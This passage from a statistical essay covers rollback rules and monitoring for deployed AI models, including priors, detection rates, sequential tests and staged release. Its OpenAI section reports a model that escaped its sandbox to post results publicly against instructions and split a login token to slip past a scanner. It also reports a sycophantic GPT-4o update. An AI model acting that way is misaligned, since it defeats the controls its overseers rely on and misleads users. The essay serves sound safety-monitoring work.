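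The overall error is the product of these two ratios. For calculator hacking, that error was a factor of 21. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of at most about 2.5, which leaves a factor of at least eight for the simulated environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main reason was that the sampling pipeline differed from the one in production, and say they have since fixed this. Their explanation is plausible for a behaviour that depends on a browser tool. The two kinds of error can point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so a forecast that matches the count may still contain both.

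The forecast was open to doubt before release because GPT-5.2's rate of calculator hacking in production was 11.0 per 100,000, more than six times the rate forecast for its successor. The new model might have improved that much, or the simulation might have been suppressing the behaviour. Simulating GPT-5.2 on its own conversations and comparing the result with its known production rate would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Used as a forecast, GPT-5.2's production rate would have been off by a factor of 3.2, an unremarkable change between releases.

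OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for deployment decisions, because a predicted jump in some failure may be an artefact of the simulation. A predicted fall may also be an artefact, and trusting it by mistake is more dangerous.

Using Bayes' rule to choose among the causes in the table would compare only those causes, a limitation Box warns about. In his example, an analyst considers three models and finds that one has a probability of 99.8%. If an overlooked fourth model is a thousand times more probable than those three together, the favoured model's true probability is about 0.1%. Checking the favoured explanation against the details of the data can reveal that an explanation is missing, and may suggest what it is. For example, if changed use caused the extra failures, they should come mainly from the new kinds of conversation.

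### Evidence needed to cross a threshold

An estimate can move a long way without affecting any decision, so it is more useful to call it overturned when the evidence moves it past a threshold at which the developer would act differently. Suppose the developer in the running example will restrict the model if, after the first million conversations, the rate is more likely than not to be above 30 per million. It will remove a burdensome safeguard once it is 95% confident that the rate is below 1 per million. Under the prior, the probability of a rate above 30 per million is 1.7%, and the probability of a rate below 1 per million is 1.8%.

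If p is known, the belief after k detected failures is Gamma(2 + k, 0.2 + np). The upward decision requires the median of this distribution to exceed 30, and the downward decision requires its 95th percentile to fall below 1. With no detected failures, the downward decision therefore requires 0.2 + np to reach 4.74. The other rows average over uncertainty in p, including Beta(17, 5), which comes from planted failures, and a wider version, Beta(3, 3), for natural failures that are harder to detect.

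| Knowledge of detection | Upwards: detected failures in the first million | Downwards: conversations with none detected |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 35 | 4.5 million |
| Beta(17, 5) | 29 | 6.2 million |
| Beta(3, 3) | 26 | 70 million |
| p = 0.2 | 11 | 23 million |
| Uniform prior on p | 31 | Never; confidence stops at 18% |

Thirty-five confirmed failures are enough for the upward decision whatever the developer believes about p, provided that belief is independent of its belief about λ. This follows from the one-sided bound, because imperfect detection can only make the true number of failures higher than the confirmed count. The downward decision depends almost entirely on how well the developer knows p. Replacing the Beta(17, 5) prior on p with Beta(3, 3) lowers the upward requirement by three failures but multiplies the downward requirement by eleven.

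The two columns also use different standards of proof. If the developer required 95% confidence before restricting the model, it would need 45 failures at p = 1, 17 at p = 0.2 and 42 with a uniform prior on p. Those counts are still attainable, but under the uniform prior no count gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.

A developer whose monitoring catches only one failure in five (p = 0.2) needs a lower count to overturn the estimate, but would usually have to wait longer to reach it than one with perfect monitoring. If the true rate is 40 failures per million conversations, perfect monitoring has an 81% chance of detecting the required 35 or more in the first million. At p = 0.2, the chance of detecting the required 11 or more is only 18%.

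A safe model can also fail to meet the requirement for the downward decision on schedule. If its true rate is 0.5 failures per million conversations and detection is perfect, it has only a 10% chance of completing 4.5 million conversations without a failure. A single detected failure raises the required number of conversations to 6.1 million.

### How the prior's weight changes the answer

All of these figures depend on giving the pre-release estimate the weight of two failures. The next table keeps its mean at 10 per million and changes the weight:

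| Prior | Upwards, p = 1 | Upwards, p = 0.2 | Downwards, p = 1 | Downwards, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1, 0.1) | 33 failures | 9 | 2.9 million conversations | 14 million |
| Gamma(2, 0.2) | 35 | 11 | 4.5 million | 23 million |
| Gamma(4, 0.4) | 39 | 15 | 7.4 million | 37 million |
| Gamma(10, 1) | 51 | 27 | 14.7 million | 74 million |

Poor detection makes a heavy prior much harder to overturn upwards. A prior with the weight of ten failures represents as much exposure as a million perfectly monitored conversations, but five times as much as a million monitored at p = 0.2. At that detection rate, overturning the prior takes 27 detected failures, which correspond to a rate of 135 per million, far above the threshold of 30. A developer that overstates the weight of its tests therefore makes it harder for deployment evidence to correct an estimate that is dangerously low.

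With a uniform prior on p, and a prior on the failure rate that has the weight of two failures, confidence that the rate is below 1 can never exceed 18% if no failures are detected, however many conversations there are. If the prior on the rate has the weight of four failures, the limit falls to 0.8%. With the weight of one failure, 95% confidence is possible in principle, but it takes roughly 10²¹ conversations.

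The shape of the prior also affects how much evidence it takes to overturn the estimate. At p = 1, the running gamma prior requires 35 detected failures, or 4.5 million conversations without one. The lognormal distribution it approximates would require about 33 failures, or 7.4 million conversations without one. The second figure is higher because the lognormal gives less probability to very low rates. Clustering raises both requirements. If the variance-to-mean ratio is 10 and p = 1, the gamma prior requires 74 failures, or 45 million conversations without one.

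These calculations apply to a single planned look at the count. A developer that looks every day has more chances to be misled by an unusual week, so its withdrawal rule has to allow for the extra chances.

Evidence strong enough to overturn the estimate tends to conflict with the prior. Under the prior, at p = 1, the probability of 35 or more failures in the first million conversations was 1.2%, and the probability of detecting none in 4.5 million was about 0.2%. The developer should therefore plant new failures to confirm that its monitoring still works before removing the safeguard. Before imposing a permanent restriction, it should have reviewers confirm the 35 failures and check whether they share a cause.

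## Monitoring after launch and rules for withdrawing a model

A developer that checks its failure count every day should decide before release what evidence would make it withdraw the model. If it waits until failures arrive, it can find a reason to excuse each bad week. A criterion set in advance is called a rollback rule, because the usual remedy is to roll back to the previous version.

### Two rules

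The simpler rule uses a ceiling c for the failure rate. The developer withdraws the model when

P(λ > c, given the data) > a chosen level

The previous section used a rule of this kind, with a ceiling of 30 failures per million conversations and a probability level of 50%. The right level depends on how much damage each of the two mistakes does. If leaving a bad model in use does four times as much damage as withdrawing a good one, the developer should withdraw the model once the probability that it is bad reaches 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. When monitoring catches one failure in five, this lowers the number of detected failures needed for withdrawal in the first million conversations from 11 to 8.

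A ceiling makes no distinction between a rate of 31 and a rate of 3,000. The alternative is to compare the expected harm of continuing with the cost of stopping. Suppose the developer values the harm from each failure at $10,000, and the previous model fails 5 times per million conversations. Returning to that model would cost $200,000 per million conversations because it is less useful. The developer should then withdraw the new model when

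(posterior mean of λ − 5) × $10,000 > $200,000

or when the mean exceeds 25 per million. In the first million conversations, this takes 29 detected failures if detection is perfect, 9 if p = 0.2, and 24 with a uniform prior on p. The rule also covers missed failures, because it uses λ rather than the detected rate.

The two rules can lead to different decisions. If there is a 95% chance that the rate is 5 and a 5% chance that it is 1,000, a ceiling of 30 gives no reason to withdraw the model at either probability level. But the mean is about 55, so the expected-harm rule gives a reason to withdraw it. The expected-harm rule also favours a pause when stopping does little harm, as was the case when the CDC suspended the rotavirus vaccine.

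Withdrawing a model can reduce failures but increase total loss. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) points out that a measure that counts only the system's failures will favour withdrawal however much loss the replacement adds. In one of his simulations, a system began to fail on 20% of cases. The fallback failed on 1%, but running it on each case added a loss equal to a fifth of a failure. Switching to the fallback cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41 but raised the total loss from 220 to 229.

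### A running score

Both rules use the whole posterior. A simpler approach, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, compares just two rates, an acceptable λ₀ and an unacceptable λ₁. The detected count has a Poisson distribution with mean nλp, so the ratio of its probabilities at the two rates is

[(nλ₁p)^k e^(−nλ₁p)] / [(nλ₀p)^k e^(−nλ₀p)] = (λ₁/λ₀)^k e^(−np(λ₁−λ₀))

and the logarithm of this ratio is

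score = k·ln(λ₁/λ₀) − np(λ₁ − λ₀)

The detection probability p cancels from the first term but not from the second. Each detected failure therefore adds the same amount to the score however good the monitoring is. Use without detected failures lowers the score in proportion to p, because it is evidence of safety only to the extent that monitoring would have caught a failure.

In Wald's test, the developer keeps monitoring until the score crosses an upper or a lower limit. For a 5% chance of each kind of error, the limits are approximately +2.94 and −2.94, the natural logarithms of odds of 19 to 1 for and against λ₁.

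Suppose a good model has a true rate of λ₀ = 10 failures per million conversations, a bad one has a rate of λ₁ = 50, and monitoring detects one failure in five. The good model will produce about two detected failures per million conversations, and the bad one about ten. The table shows how the average score per million conversations depends on the value of p that the developer assumes.

| Assumed p (true value 0.2) | Score for the bad model | Score for the good model |
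|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +14.1 | +1.2 |
| 0.1 | +12.1 | −0.8 |
| 0.2 | +8.1 | −4.8 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | −12.8 |
| 0.8 | −15.9 | −28.8 |

With the correct p, the bad model's score typically crosses the upper limit after about 400,000 conversations. If the developer assumes that p is 0.8, the test clears the bad model about 95% of the time, usually within 200,000 conversations. Overstating p by a factor of just over two is enough to make the score fall on average when it should rise, so collecting more conversations does not correct the error.

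A developer that is unsure of p can calculate the score at both ends of p's credible range. It should withdraw the model if the score crosses the upper limit even at the highest credible p, and clear it only if the score crosses the lower limit even at the lowest. Averaging over a uniform prior on p is less useful. With that averaging, ten detections in a million conversations give a score of −0.7, which is almost no evidence either way, because a model with a rate of 10 per million would produce the same count under perfect detection. The score also treats failures as independent, so a developer should group copies of the same exploit before calculating it.

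### Checking every day

A standard statistical test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the analyst uses it once, and each repeat on the growing data adds another chance. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 comparisons between two streams of data with identical distributions. They tested after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs.

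Frequentists, who judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong in repeated use, respond by raising the threshold. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of planned looks, so with an overall level of 5%, each of ten looks gets 0.5%. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses this correction in a monitor that checks at fixed intervals. The monitor is meant to raise an alarm only when the deployed system has become inadequate for the decision it supports, not whenever the data change.

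Bayesians reply that the evidence does not depend on how often anyone looked at it. In the gamma update, the posterior contains k and np but not the number of looks. Wang and Boukai (2025), in *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data*, apply this principle to drug side effects. Their test needs no schedule for dividing the permitted error among looks. One version includes a no-decision region, which suits a developer with too little evidence to withdraw a model or clear it.

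Simulations support the Bayesian reply, within limits. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, describe a simulation in which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder collected data until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or the sample reached 25. The odds remained accurate. When they were 3.5 to 1, for example, the favoured hypothesis had produced the data about 3.5 times as often as the other. But Rouder drew the true parameter values from the same prior he used in the analysis. De Heide and Grünwald argue that the odds can lose this accuracy when analysts choose a prior for convenience and then ask how the method performs at a particular true value.

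The two-rate score can lead a developer to withdraw a model whose failure rate is acceptable. Suppose the developer gives rates of 10 and 50 equal prior odds and withdraws the model whenever the odds of 50 reach 19 to 1. A model with a rate of 10 has only about a 3% chance of ever triggering withdrawal, however often the developer checks, but a model with a rate of 20 has a 40% chance. The developer may consider 20 acceptable, but the prior gave that rate no probability, so a moderately high count raises the odds of 50.

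Understating p has the same effect. If monitoring catches twice as many failures as the developer assumes, the chance of withdrawing a model with a rate of 10 also rises from 3% to 40%. Correcting for repeated looks would not remove this error. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) reports a similar result from a real-world example involving medical products, where correcting for systematic error in the data changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks did.

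A Bayesian rule can also raise many false alarms even when it works as intended. With a level of 50%, up to half of all withdrawals may involve acceptable models even if the prior is exactly right. Whether that is too many depends on the losses used to set the level.

### Tests from vaccines and software

Wald's test requires the developer to choose λ₁, and the choice matters. With λ₀ = 10 and a true rate of 20, the average score rises if the developer chose λ₁ = 20 and falls if it chose 50. In 2011, Kulldorff and colleagues published a version for vaccine safety that removes the choice by using whichever higher rate fits the data best. If μ is the count expected at the acceptable rate, and k is larger than μ, the score becomes

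(μ − k) + k·ln(k/μ)

Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, report that the CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored all new childhood vaccines this way, with weekly analyses. The threshold for the score depends on how long surveillance will last. If it ends when the expected count reaches 10, a threshold of 3.47 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. A single test at the end would need 16 events to signal, while the continuous test needs 20 at that point because it also allows stopping early.

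When each failure is detected with probability p, μ = npλ₀, so the maximized test also depends on p. Ten detected failures in a million conversations give a score of 8.1 if p = 0.2, where μ is 2. If the developer wrongly assumes p = 0.8, μ is 8 and the score is only 0.2. The score still rises, so this test would not clear the bad model quickly, as Wald's test would. But it rises so slowly that an alarm would take about 17 million conversations, in which the model would fail about 850 times.

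A single early event can trigger the maximized test. With p = 0.2 and a threshold of 3.47, one detected failure in the first 5,800 conversations would be enough. Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring at least three to six events before the test can signal. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, and surveillance that ends at an expected count of 20, requiring three events instead of one raises the chance of detection from 92% to 94%. It also shortens the average time to detection, because ignoring the earliest events allows a lower threshold later. Monitoring must still begin with the first user, since the required events could all come early.

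Software companies often compare a new version with the old one instead of with a fixed rate. In a canary test, they randomly assign a small share of users to the new version while a control group keeps the old one. Lindon and colleagues developed tests for Netflix that remain valid however often engineers check the results. These tests raised no false alarms in 100 simulated comparisons. In a real canary test where a bug stopped some videos from playing, they detected the drop in successful starts in 11 seconds. Netflix's existing tests would have taken at least 30 minutes.

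A comparison of this kind has an advantage when detection is imperfect. Wang and Boukai give the probability that an observed side effect comes from a patient on the new treatment, and the same formula works for detected failures:

γ/(γ + z)

Here γ is the new model's failure rate divided by the old one's, and z is the number of old-model conversations for each new-model one. If the new model handles 5% of traffic, z is 19. The new model should then account for 5% of detected failures if the two are equally safe (γ = 1), and 21% if it fails five times as often (γ = 5). These shares don't depend on the detection probability as long as it is the same for both models. If the new model fails five times as often but its failures are one-fifth as likely to be detected, its share is again 5%.

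AI failures occur far less often than video starts, so a test that counts them takes longer. Lindon and colleagues warn that usage patterns are likely to change during a long test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) handles this by comparing counts from versions that run at the same time, while allowing the underlying rates to vary over time.

Small changes are hard to catch even when every failure is visible. deVadoss simulated 2,000 deployments of 2,000 cases each, in which the failure rate rose from 2% halfway through. When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after an average of 55 further cases. When it rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm in only 45% of the deployments, after an average of 490 further cases. These simulations leave out grader error. If the monitor had caught only one failure in five, a failure rate of 20% would have looked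 like 4%, below the 5% limit the simulated deployments had to meet.

### Two withdrawals at OpenAI

OpenAI's accounts of two withdrawals show what evidence has led a company to withdraw a model. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model sycophantic, had gone through a small randomized comparison before the full release. OpenAI judged the result from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage patterns. People often like flattery, so these measures were more likely to favor the sycophantic model than to reveal the problem. A randomized comparison cancels the detection probability p only when p is above zero, which means the measures must be able to detect at least some failures.

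After the full release, OpenAI watched early usage, internal signals and user feedback for two days, then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. The full rollback began the next day and took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so exposure over those few days was very large.

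OpenAI gives no sycophancy rate, complaint count or threshold for the decision. A numerical rule for the failures it was tracking would not have helped, because sycophancy was not among them. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that a monitor may have almost no power to detect a change that its metric does not match, although a person might notice the change after a few observations. OpenAI had given its expert testers' doubts less weight than the favourable ratings. It has since committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when the ratings look good.

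The other withdrawal was of an OpenAI model designed to work alone for long periods and released only to some of the company's staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two of the incidents that led the company to pause access. In one, the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and posted the results to a public GitHub page. In the other, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later.

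OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited internal access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI does not state how many situations it replayed, what share of unwanted actions the safeguards caught, or what result would have kept the model offline. Without the number of sessions and the detection probability, readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate from those weeks.

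Acting on a few incidents can still be sound. Suppose a safe model would break out of its sandbox once in 100,000 sessions and an unsafe one once in 1,000. If monitoring catches half of escapes, a single detected escape in the first 1,000 sessions multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by about 60. For a severe failure, that increase could easily justify a pause under the expected-harm rule.

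The lack of a stated threshold matters more for accountability, because outsiders cannot tell whether the same evidence would lead to a pause next time, when the model might be a profitable public product. Known failures should have thresholds even if, as a critic of numerical rules could argue, no rule written beforehand would have named either failure. That objection is a good reason to also let staff withdraw a model for causes the rule does not mention. The response can also be gradual. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measures that increase with severity, from extra logging to human confirmation to isolating the system.

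### Staged release

A staged release gives the model to a small share of users first and expands access as evidence accumulates. This limits how many conversations take place after a problem is detected and before the developer can respond, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to detect the problem.

For example, a product might have 10 million conversations a day and a model that fails 50 times per million conversations. With p = 0.2, the score needs about 400,000 conversations to reach its upper limit, and reviewers then take two days to confirm the failures. In a full release, the score reaches the limit within about an hour, but the model handles another 20 million conversations during the review and fails about 1,000 times. With 1% of traffic, the score takes four days to reach the limit, but the model fails about 30 times before the review ends.

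A stage with too few conversations reveals very little. In 100,000 conversations, monitoring would detect one of this model's failures on average, and would detect none 37% of the time. In a million conversations, the chance of detecting none is about 1 in 22,000. But even after a million conversations without a detected failure, the developer in the running example would assign only a 6% probability to a rate below 1 per million. An early stage can therefore rule out a very bad model with far fewer conversations than it would take to establish that a model is very safe.

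The first users may also be unrepresentative. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it might add an early testing phase for volunteers, but volunteers probably use a model differently from the general public. Exploits that spread between users may not appear until access is wide. The developer should therefore allow for some transport error in the prior for each new stage, and treat the full release as another stage with its own rollback rule.

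### After a patch

A developer that patches a model has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. deVadoss takes the strict view that a claim about failure rates holds only for the exact configuration tested, including the prompts, tools and memory, so any change invalidates it. That is sensible for a formal certificate, but starting an internal estimate from nothing would waste information about a model that may have changed very little.

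Suppose the developer detected ten failures in the first million conversations at p = 0.2, which gives Gamma(12, 0.4), with a mean of 30 per million. It then patches the model and detects no failures in the next million. The table compares three ways to treat the earlier evidence. The last column shows the result if the patch also made failures harder to detect, reducing p to 0.05.

| Belief at the time of the patch | Mean | After a quiet million, p = 0.2 | After a quiet million, p = 0.05 |
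|---|---|---|---|
| Old posterior at full weight, Gamma(12, 0.4) | 30 | 20 | 27 |
| Old posterior with the weight of two failures, Gamma(2, 0.067) | 30 | 7.5 | 17 |
| Original forecast, Gamma(2, 0.2) | 10 | 5 | 8 |

Keeping the full posterior assumes that the patch did nothing, so the estimate is slow to reflect a real improvement. Returning to the original forecast ignores the evidence that it was too low by a factor of about three. The middle option keeps the posterior mean but gives it only as much weight as the changes between OpenAI's releases seemed to justify. If the developer has already tested the patch on stored failures, it can also lower that mean. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a more formal version that models failures over time, with the model version and tools as covariates, to estimate the effect of each fix.

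The last column shows why the developer must measure p again. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) used 434 recorded runs to study monitors that predict when a robot will fail. They measured how often a monitor ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful run of the same task, where 50% is chance. An unchanged monitor scored 62% on its original task and 54% after a switch of task or control model. Each switch changed both the task and the model's weights, so the study can't show how much a patch alone would lower the score.

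Frequent patches also bring back the problem of repeated looks, because each patch gives the developer another chance to get a bad model approved by luck. deVadoss simulated sequences of 24 approval attempts in which some versions had failure rates exactly at the permitted limit. When every attempt was tested at the 5% level, at least one of these unacceptable versions passed in 23% of the sequences. Halving that level at each attempt reduced this to 1%, but then only 21% of acceptable versions passed.

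A third method, alpha-investing, adds to the permitted error after each approval. It passed 92% of acceptable versions and kept false approvals to about 3% of the total, although 34% of the sequences included at least one false approval. A developer that patches often can reasonably accept a small share of false approvals for everyday failures. For a failure that could be catastrophic even once, the developer should limit the chance of any false approval and accept that some good patches will wait for more evidence.
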